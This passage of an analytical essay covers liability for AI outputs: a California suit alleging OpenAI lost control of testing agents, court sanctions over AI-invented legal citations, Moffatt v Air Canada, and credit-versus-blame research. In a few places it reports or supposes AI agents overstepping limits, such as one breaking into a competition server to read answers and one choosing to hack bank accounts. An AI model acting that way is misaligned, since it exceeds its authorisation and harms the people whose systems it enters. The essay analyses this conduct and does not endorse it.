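California's own claims are not for negligence, and foreseeing harm may not be enough to prove a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. OpenAI did not promote hacking, so California has to rely more on OpenAI's decision to run the tests despite what it knew.

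The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation each, the penalties would total a little over $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, so an order to change how it tests its models would matter far more.

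OpenAI was both provider and user in these tests, so the case is simpler than many that will follow. Suppose a customer tells a publicly available agent to get the highest possible score in a security competition, and it breaks into the organiser's server to read the answers. The customer set the goal, but the provider is likely to know much more about what the agent might do to reach it, and could have restricted its tools. Under the taskforce's approach, the provider would probably be liable unless the break-in was unforeseeable. The customer could also be liable if they had seen the agent do something similar before and left it running, even if they had given it only a one-sentence instruction.

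## The duty to check an output before using it

A person can also become responsible for an output by using it. The clearest example is a lawyer who files court decisions that a model invented. The lawyer has to answer for them, however careful the prompt was and whoever wrote it.

A lawyer who asks a language model for a precedent may get an invented case with a convincing name, reference number and quotation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings on such inventions. It held an estimated 712 rulings at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The true number of inventions must be higher, because the database can include only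 those that somebody noticed.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

The leading English ruling is the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness claim. His barrister, a trainee, cited five cases that do not exist, one of which had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's lawyers complained, she drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results.

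In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. His side submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge handling the case.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. The sources it named were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

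Better prompting is no substitute for checking the output. A tax tribunal had suggested, among other precautions, telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure, but the High Court did not think that this materially reduced the risk. A case from Beijing shows how a detailed request can make a fabricated precedent more dangerous. 环球网 reports that a lawyer in a shareholding dispute gave the Tongzhou district court two precedents that matched the facts and supported the claim perfectly. The formatting made the judge suspicious. Both case numbers were real, but one belonged to an unrelated loan dispute, and the lawyer admitted summarising the facts of the current dispute to obtain the precedents.

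The High Court can criticise a lawyer publicly, order them to pay costs, strike out the case or refer them to their regulator. It can also start proceedings for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, or involve the police if a lawyer seems to have deceived the court deliberately. It has warned that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

A judge had already ordered Ayinde's barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court referred the barrister, her supervising solicitor and Al-Haroun's solicitor to their regulators. It found enough grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her training. It cleared a paralegal who had passed every question on to the lawyers.

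### Whether trusting the tool is an excuse

Al-Haroun's solicitor did not realise that the cases were invented. This protected him from contempt proceedings, which require knowledge that the material is false or a lack of honest belief in it, but it did not excuse his failure to check. Courts elsewhere have generally made the same distinction, and honest trust in the output has affected the penalty more than the finding of fault.

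In February 2026, New York federal judge Katherine Polk Failla ended a case because a lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept answering requests to correct his filings with documents that contained more fake citations. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) describes this as a rare step. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, apparently about the same case, reports that the lawyer must also pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use.

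Pleading ignorance has not worked either. 快科技's *官司双方全靠AI代写 庭审现场AI互掐！美国法庭奇葩一幕惹怒法官* (2026) describes a contract dispute in Mississippi in which lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. One said she had not known that AI makes things up, although she had previously been warned about it. Two others had signed documents from colleagues without reading them. The court removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from appearing before it for two years.

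A Chinese court was milder with a lawyer who submitted false material in a case in Yichang, which Jimu News reported on in July 2026. The case concerned a product falsely sold as medicine. The lawyer's precedents included a case number that did not exist, a real number belonging to an unrelated criminal case, and an altered passage from an official interpretation of the law. The lawyer explained that an assistant had compiled the material with AI and nobody had fully checked it. The Xiling District Court answered that using AI does not excuse submitting false material, and reprimanded the lawyer at the hearing.

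Of these courts, the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, came closest to accepting the excuse. A trial judge in the state had trusted an AI tool and relied on four judgments that do not exist. The High Court accepted that this was a good-faith mistake, according to Nidhi (2026), in *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct*. It considered the merits for itself and upheld the trial judge's order. The Supreme Court of India declared in *Gummadi Usha Rani v Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), an order of 27 February, that relying on such judgments is misconduct, not an error in decision-making.

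The same two judges went further on 2 July, in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six precedents. Three of the references matched no judgment, and the other three led to real judgments that did not contain the quoted paragraphs. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside and held that a decision is void if any invented precedent enters into it, whether or not the precedent affected the outcome. It also held that lawyers commit misconduct if they cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them, and told the Bar Council of India to draw up disciplinary measures.

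Under that rule, the decision cannot stand even if it was made in good faith and the parties were innocent. The bank said its lawyer had not cited the false precedents and the tribunal had found them itself, but the bank still lost the order it had won.

### Who has to check

Usually the person who signs or files a document has to check it, but colleagues can share the blame. The High Court expects heads of chambers and managing partners to make sure their lawyers understand the duty. In Chicago, a court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented the law 14 times, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In Delaware, three lawyers broke professional rules with a brief containing invented authorities, but the judge fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the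 third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

The check also has to be independent of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent American case, the judge ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed what it wrote.

### A chatbot that answers customers

A business usually can't read its chatbot's answers before the customer does. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal still held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim.

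Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused the reduction because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

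The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but Rivers held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. This is reasonable because Air Canada wrote the policy and could check the chatbot's answers against it far more easily than a grieving customer could. By contrast, the journalist who asked ChatGPT about Mark Walters had the court document himself and several reasons to distrust the answer.

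Rivers did not explain how much care would have been enough. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so he had no evidence of precautions to weigh against the wrong answer. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may not have been a generative model.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but later authorities have taken a similar view, including the German court that held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's claims. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also thinks a business cannot avoid liability merely because a chatbot produced the false information. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a company may have been careless in how it designed, tested or deployed the system.

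The people who set up the chatbot should test it on likely customer questions, compare the answers with the company's current terms, and repeat the test when either changes. They should take more care with answers about money or safety, and act quickly on complaints. Three days after Moffatt sent a screenshot, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. If the same answer had misled another passenger a month later, the airline would have had even less of an excuse.

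### Publishing a text that a model wrote

The publisher of an AI-written article is in a similar position to a lawyer, because an editor can read the text before anyone else does. The editor needs to check names, quotations and accusations against documents or with the people concerned. Checking an allegation of theft calls for much more care than checking an opening time.

How far checking an output protects its publisher depends on the country. In the United States, a thorough check may defeat a defamation claim by showing that the publisher was not careless. In England, a publisher can be liable even if it took care, though its checks can support the public interest defence.

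The U.S. Copyright Office rejects authorship by adoption, so an editor who approves an AI-generated article without changing a word gets no U.S. copyright in it. Approval can still make a person liable for what the article says. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) discusses liability for AI-generated statements that a person has adopted, authorised or held out as their own.

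These rules are compatible because they protect different people. Copyright protects whoever shaped the words, while liability for a false statement protects the people it misleads or harms, and the harm is the same whoever chose the words. The difference long predates AI. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter doesn't own the copyright in it, but the subject of the letter can sue the newspaper for libel.

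Making liability depend on authorship would also create a bad incentive. A lawyer who filed a model's brief without reading it would be safer than one who rewrote half of it and missed an error in the other half.

The editor carries the risk of a text that anyone may copy, but chose to publish it and can earn money from it without owning it. In Britain, the rule on computer-generated works might also give the editor the copyright.

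### When there is too much to check, or nobody can judge it

A duty to check is meaningless if the person can't carry it out, and sometimes there is too much to check. A South Korean judge, quoted in IT之家's *AI幻觉让法官头疼，韩国计划向滥用AI的律师开罚单* (2026), complained of having to verify every citation one by one. India's Supreme Court worried about the same burden.

Lawyers decide how many citations a judge receives, so a lawyer who has time to check only ten cases can cite ten. If lawyers did not have to check their citations, the work would fall on judges and opponents. Some of it already does, and ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that American judges have admonished lawyers for not noticing their opponents' fake citations.

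Software can do only part of the checking. South Korea's court website now lets users verify that a case number exists, but a tool like that would have caught only three of the six precedents in the Indian insolvency case. Specialist research tools that look up real documents also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer, even at the lower rate. Newer tools may do better.

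Another solution is to limit what the system may produce. Britain's solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm, in 2025. The Supreme Court of India noted that the firm's system cannot propose case law and acts only when the client approves a step, and that named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

The objection is stronger when the output is too technical to judge. A doctor can look up a drug dose, but often can't work out why software has marked a shadow on a scan as harmless. If the doctor's approval is only a formality, making the doctor liable won't prevent many errors.

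English law doesn't require doctors to verify every output, however. Under the *Bolam* test, professionals are not negligent if they act as a responsible body of their colleagues would. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says this test still applies to clinicians who use AI. For the scan, the doctor would probably need to know how reliable the software is on patients like this one, and investigate further when its answer conflicts with the symptoms. The hospital is better placed than the doctor to test the software. Clyde & Co add that the National Health Service trusts that run hospitals will owe patients a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust can't escape liability by giving the task to someone else.

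The designer of the fox poster can't confirm that no illustrator has ever drawn a similar fox, because there is no complete list to check, whereas a lawyer can confirm that a case is real by finding it. An image search and a look through well-known children's books would still be sensible before printing, whether the designer wrote one prompt or revised it 200 times.

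## Whether credit and blame should follow the same test

An editor who publishes a model's article unchanged gets no American copyright in it, but may have to pay damages if it libels somebody. This can look unfair, because an editor who did too little to count as the author may also have done too little to deserve the blame.

Set out in steps, the case for a single test is:

1. People are responsible for something, good or bad, only as far as they controlled it.
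2. Tests of authorship measure how much of an output a person controlled.
3. So somebody who controlled too little to be the author controlled too little to deserve blame.

This works only if "control" means the same thing throughout, and if credit and blame need the same amount of it.

### Controlling an act and controlling a picture

Most philosophers accept that responsibility requires some kind of control, but they disagree about what kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives one standard view, on which the person must have been able to act differently. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require something weaker, which they call guidance control. People have it over an action if the action comes from their own way of making decisions and that way is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, a person deciding that way would usually recognise a good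 reason to do something else and would sometimes act on one. Guidance control over a consequence also requires that the consequence depend on what the person does.

Suppose the designer prints the fox poster, and the fox turns out to come from the children's book. The designer would have stopped the printing if somebody had pointed this out beforehand. The designer therefore had guidance control over the printing, and the copies depended on the decision to print, even if the model drew every line of the fox.

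Responsibility may well require control, but the designer has to control an act, such as printing, posting or filing. The U.S. Copyright Office asks about control over composition, line and colour. A person can have complete control over the act while having almost none over the picture.

### Knowledge and carelessness

A defender of the single test can reply that the harm comes from something in the picture that the designer didn't know about. That is a good objection, but it is about knowledge, not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that philosophers usually treat the two as separate conditions and require both for praise or blame.

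Philosophers disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. Michael Zimmerman thinks people must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that happened could result. Others, including Fischer, think believing that somebody might be harmed is enough. The difference matters for generative models. An editor who publishes a generated article unread knows that it may contain some false accusation, but doesn't know that it will accuse a particular radio host of embezzlement. That ignorance may excuse the editor on Zimmerman's view, but not on the more general one.

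Carelessness is harder to explain, because careless people often don't think about the risk. One solution is to trace the blame back to an earlier moment when the person had control, such as when a solicitor decided to file the research without checking it. Murray argues in *The Place of the Trace* that control-based theories can't explain some kinds of negligence any other way.

Zimmerman objects that the solicitor is to blame for skipping the check only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing. Blame for not knowing depends in turn on an earlier act or omission, which must meet the same condition. The blame must therefore trace back to a time when the solicitor knowingly did wrong, and many careless people may never have done so.

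Other philosophers avoid the regress by saying that people can deserve blame for what they should and could have known. They often use cases of forgetting. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A long dispute with the school distracts her, and she returns to find the dog unconscious. She meant no harm and made no earlier careless choice, yet most people think she is to blame. Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people wrongly infer a lack of concern from the bad result. But Murray and colleagues found in a 2019 study that people's judgments depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

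The solicitor is an easier case than Alessandra, because he had the databases, the time and a professional duty to use them. He had no control over the wording of the invented citations, but he is to blame because he could control what went to the court and failed to do so.

Credit has no equivalent of this. If someone should have foreseen that the model would write a good poem but didn't, that is no reason to praise them for it. Credit depends on control a person exercised, while blame can also depend on control they neglected to exercise. So the conclusion in step 3 doesn't follow even if both kinds of responsibility rest on control.

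### What authorship tests would do to blame

Tests of authorship may not always measure control. The American test does, but the British and Indian rules on computer-generated works mainly depend on who caused the work to be made. If blame followed authorship, a designer in London who typed "a fox in a red coat" might be to blame for everything in the picture, while a designer in New York who typed the same words might be to blame for none of it.

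Applying the Chinese test to blame would be even stranger. Zhou, the claimant in the cat pendant case, lost for lack of records. Under the same test, a person who deleted their prompts would be less to blame than one who kept them.

Experiments do suggest that ordinary people's blame depends partly on how much somebody steered an AI system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and asked British and American participants to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version:

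| What the user did | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told it to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Interacted with it, and it chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The 37-point drop in blame after the first row supports the idea that blame follows steering. But the user in that row gave only one instruction, which would be far too little steering to earn copyright in the United States. The instruction mattered because it contained the harmful part. The user in the last row did not even choose the goal and still got about half of the possible blame, so people seem to blame users for something besides steering, perhaps for starting the system.

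Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, offers a better way to connect authorship with responsibility. Cao thinks people are authors if their reasons shape the work as it develops. They must be able to form new reasons, reflect on them, redirect the work because of them, and reject the system's defaults. The designer of version (b) meets this standard if the revisions take effect, but not if every new prompt also changes the coat and the trees.

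Cao also thinks an author must be answerable for the work, which includes defending it, correcting it and withdrawing it if necessary. Perhaps nobody should claim to be an author without being willing to answer for the work, but that doesn't mean only authors have to answer for it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If people can be blamed only when they have enough control, nobody may be to blame for some harms. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the classic statement of this worry.

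Matthias starts from how control normally passes from a manufacturer to a user. The user learns what the product will do from the operating manual or, for simple things, from common knowledge. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement, because their makers can't say in advance what they will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer had designed the learning process correctly and couldn't have predicted the wait, and nobody else was steering the lift. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for machines they can't sufficiently control, and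 that society can't realistically do without such machines.

Unlike the lift, an image model usually doesn't keep learning from each user. But Matthias also argues that testing a neural network is the only way to find out what it has learned, and that applies to generative models too.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the move from prediction to control. The lift's manufacturer could have programmed it to answer every call within five minutes without predicting anything about the conference on the 34th floor. Matthias says in a footnote that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that work nearly perfectly, doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error. But a manufacturer that knows how often its product fails can decide which precautions are worth taking, and can deserve blame for taking too few. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to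 advertise the dangers, but treats this as a separate point. For chatbots, failure to warn is often the main issue, as in the Hangzhou case about the invented campus.

A second reply is that some gaps are harmless. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own account of ordinary accidents supports this. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society shares the cost.

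Strict liability can compensate injured people even when nobody deserves blame. The American judge Roger Traynor argued in 1944 that the risk of injury from a product can be "insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

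This leaves harms that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care. It seems correct that nobody is to blame for them, and this isn't a flaw in the theory of blame. But it becomes a problem if companies can use it to avoid paying. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Using the same test for credit and blame would make the responsibility gap much wider. In the United States, many AI-generated pictures have no author, so under that test nobody would be to blame for the harm they cause.

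### The credit-blame asymmetry

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues defend separate standards for credit and blame. They argue that recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, but that credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A language model reduces the effort and talent a user needs to produce a good text, but not the care the user owes to other people. So a student who submits a good essay by ChatGPT deserves little credit for it, while a journalist who publishes a false article by ChatGPT without checking it can deserve full blame.

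They expect this to produce "achievement gaps", in which people get useful things done but can't claim them as achievements. Cao describes the user as losing on both sides.

The argument is persuasive about moral credit, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues extend it too quickly to copyright, which they say depends on labour or creativity. Labour does not earn copyright in the United States, so someone who works hard on 200 fruitless revisions may deserve some admiration but have no copyright in the result.

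### Robin's blog post in four countries

Several of the same researchers tested whether the public agrees. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and the final sample of 1,802 matched each country's population in age and gender.

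Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written it by hand, generated it from short prompts with a standard language model, or used a "personalised" model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table gives the average change in points. "n.s." marks a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

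| Country | Participants | Credit: standard model instead of by hand | Credit: personalised instead of standard model | Blame: standard model instead of by hand | Blame: personalised instead of standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 448 | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 (n.s.) |
| **United States** | 463 | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) |
| **China** | 603 | −11.8 | +5.1 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) | +5.3 (borderline) |
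| **Singapore** | 288 | no data | +17.6 | no data | +3.7 (n.s.) |

Robin received less credit when using a standard model in all three countries that had data. The effects were moderate to large, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by how widely the answers vary) of 0.74 in Britain, 0.96 in the United States and 0.59 in China. Using a model never clearly reduced blame, and in Britain it increased blame (d = 0.67). Singapore is left out because a programming error spoiled its handwritten condition.

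Participants gave Robin most of the credit back when the model was personalised, and not significantly less than for writing by hand. This is a problem for the view that credit depends on steering, because Robin hadn't steered the personalised model any more closely. Participants seem to have credited Robin for the earlier writing used to train it. A designer who trains an add-on model on her own drawings might expect similar credit from the public, but not from the U.S. Copyright Office unless her drawings are recognisable in the output.

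In China, unlike the other countries, personalisation didn't clearly increase credit, and it slightly increased blame. The increase in blame disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Earp and colleagues suggest that some people may have assumed that a harmful post reflected faults in Robin's earlier writing.

The experiment fits the asymmetry well, but it has limits. Robin only skimmed the post in every version, and a careful Robin might have received less blame for using a model. Participants in every country gave more blame than credit, but Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable. Robin also used only short prompts, so the experiment didn't test how people judge someone who revises 200 times.

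### Newer experiments

Later research supports the findings on credit. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two British studies in which 774 participants judged identical paintings with different stories about how the artist had made them. Participants gave the artist more credit, authorship and commercial rights when told that the artist had personalised the image model.

The evidence on blame is more mixed. A 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues, which Cao summarises, found that people assigned less authorship and responsibility to creators who had more help, whether mostly from a person or from AI. This is the best evidence that the public applies something like a single test to credit and blame.

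But having an AI system as a teammate can also increase a person's share of the blame. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a harmful mistake by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against applicants, when it was unclear who had caused it. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system instead of another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers think this is because people see AI as having less autonomy and so assume the human was in charge. They did not preregister the studies.

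The two results can both be true. In Formosa's study, more help reduced responsibility, while Nyilasy and colleagues kept the amount of help the same and changed who gave it.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of those who passed the researchers' checks gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

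One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, with no share for the AI, they gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of that shift is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to grow to total 100%. Allowing for this reduces the figure to 27%.

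The remaining 27% is still worrying, because shifting fault to victims can reduce their compensation, and a few American states bar victims from recovering anything if they were even slightly at fault. These studies describe what people think and don't show that they are right. But they do suggest that jurors who rely on their intuitions about control won't reliably blame whoever could have prevented the harm.

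### The case for one rule

Using the same test for credit and blame would be consistent, and would stop people from claiming a work while disowning the harm it causes. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) found that students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. An artist might similarly tell a copyright court that every detail of a work was deliberate, then blame the model if sued for harm the work caused.

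If using a model reduces credit but not blame, people also have a reason to hide that they used one. Earp and colleagues mention this danger themselves.

A single threshold for credit and blame would be hard to set. One as high as the American test for authorship would excuse somebody who made a sexual deepfake with one sentence, and a lawyer who filed a brief unread. One low enough to hold them responsible would also make anyone who typed a sentence or approved an output its owner. Providers would fit poorly under either threshold, because their training determines much of the picture, yet almost nobody proposes to give them the copyright.

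Copyright and liability can have different thresholds because they have different purposes. Copyright is meant to reward expression, and if nobody counts as the author, anyone can use the picture for free. Liability is meant to prevent and repair injury, and the injured person bears the loss if nobody is held liable. It therefore makes sense to require more steering before granting someone a monopoly than before making them compensate a victim.

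A more flexible single test would give people credit or blame only for the features of an output that they chose. The maker of the deepfake chose the victim, and would be responsible for that but not for the lighting. This test works well for deliberate harm, and courts already take a similar approach to people who name a famous character in a prompt. It fails for carelessness, because the solicitor didn't choose any feature of the invented cases. To include him, the test would have to cover features that people merely accepted, and then the editor would also be responsible for the unread article.

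A narrower rule could deal with people who claim credit for a work but deny responsibility for the harm it causes. Courts in many countries can stop a party from contradicting a position on which it has already won. An artist who won a copyright case by proving that they chose how a fox's muzzle looked should not be able to say later that the muzzle was the model's doing. This would hold the artist to what they told the court without making authorship a condition of blame.

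Claiming too much credit can also be a wrong in itself. In five experiments with 1,705 participants, Brake, Lee and Friedman (*Not All Authors Are Equal*, 2026) asked about a poet who enters somebody else's poem in a contest. Participants thought passing off ChatGPT's poem as one's own was about as immoral as passing off a friend's. A rule requiring people to disclose their use of AI addresses this directly, which may be why Porsdam Mann and colleagues want academic authors to submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix.

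### The same logs in both cases

Even when credit and blame have separate legal tests, the same evidence often bears on both. The records that prove authorship in a Chinese court can also show what the claimant knew and intended.

Suppose the designer sues a rival for copying the poster, and submits the log of all 200 revisions. Three kinds of entry would have quite different effects:

- **"Add brass buttons and put birches behind the fox."** This helps to prove authorship, and has no bearing on blame.
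- **"Make the muzzle longer, like the one in the book."** This is strong evidence that the designer knew about the book. It also weakens the claim to authorship, because copying the muzzle isn't an original choice.
- **"Show the mayor taking the envelope, and make it look like a news photograph."** If the poster were a fake picture of a real politician, this entry would strengthen both cases. The designer composed the scene, and did so intending people to believe it.

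Only the last kind raises both credit and blame. In most commercial disputes about copied characters, a log that proves deliberate copying will reduce credit and increase blame.

A log can also help the designer's defence if it shows that they asked only for a fox in a red coat, since this supports the argument that the resemblance came from the provider's model. But it won't show whether the designer recognised the character when the picture appeared, or ran an image search before printing. A designer who wants to prove care as well as creativity should therefore record any checks too.

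People who want copyright in a picture have a reason to keep the log of their prompts, even if it incriminates them. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake has no interest in the copyright and loses nothing by deleting the log. Investigators then have to rely on the user's computer or the provider's records. A provider that keeps every prompt for this purpose also keeps the private conversations of users who have done nothing wrong.
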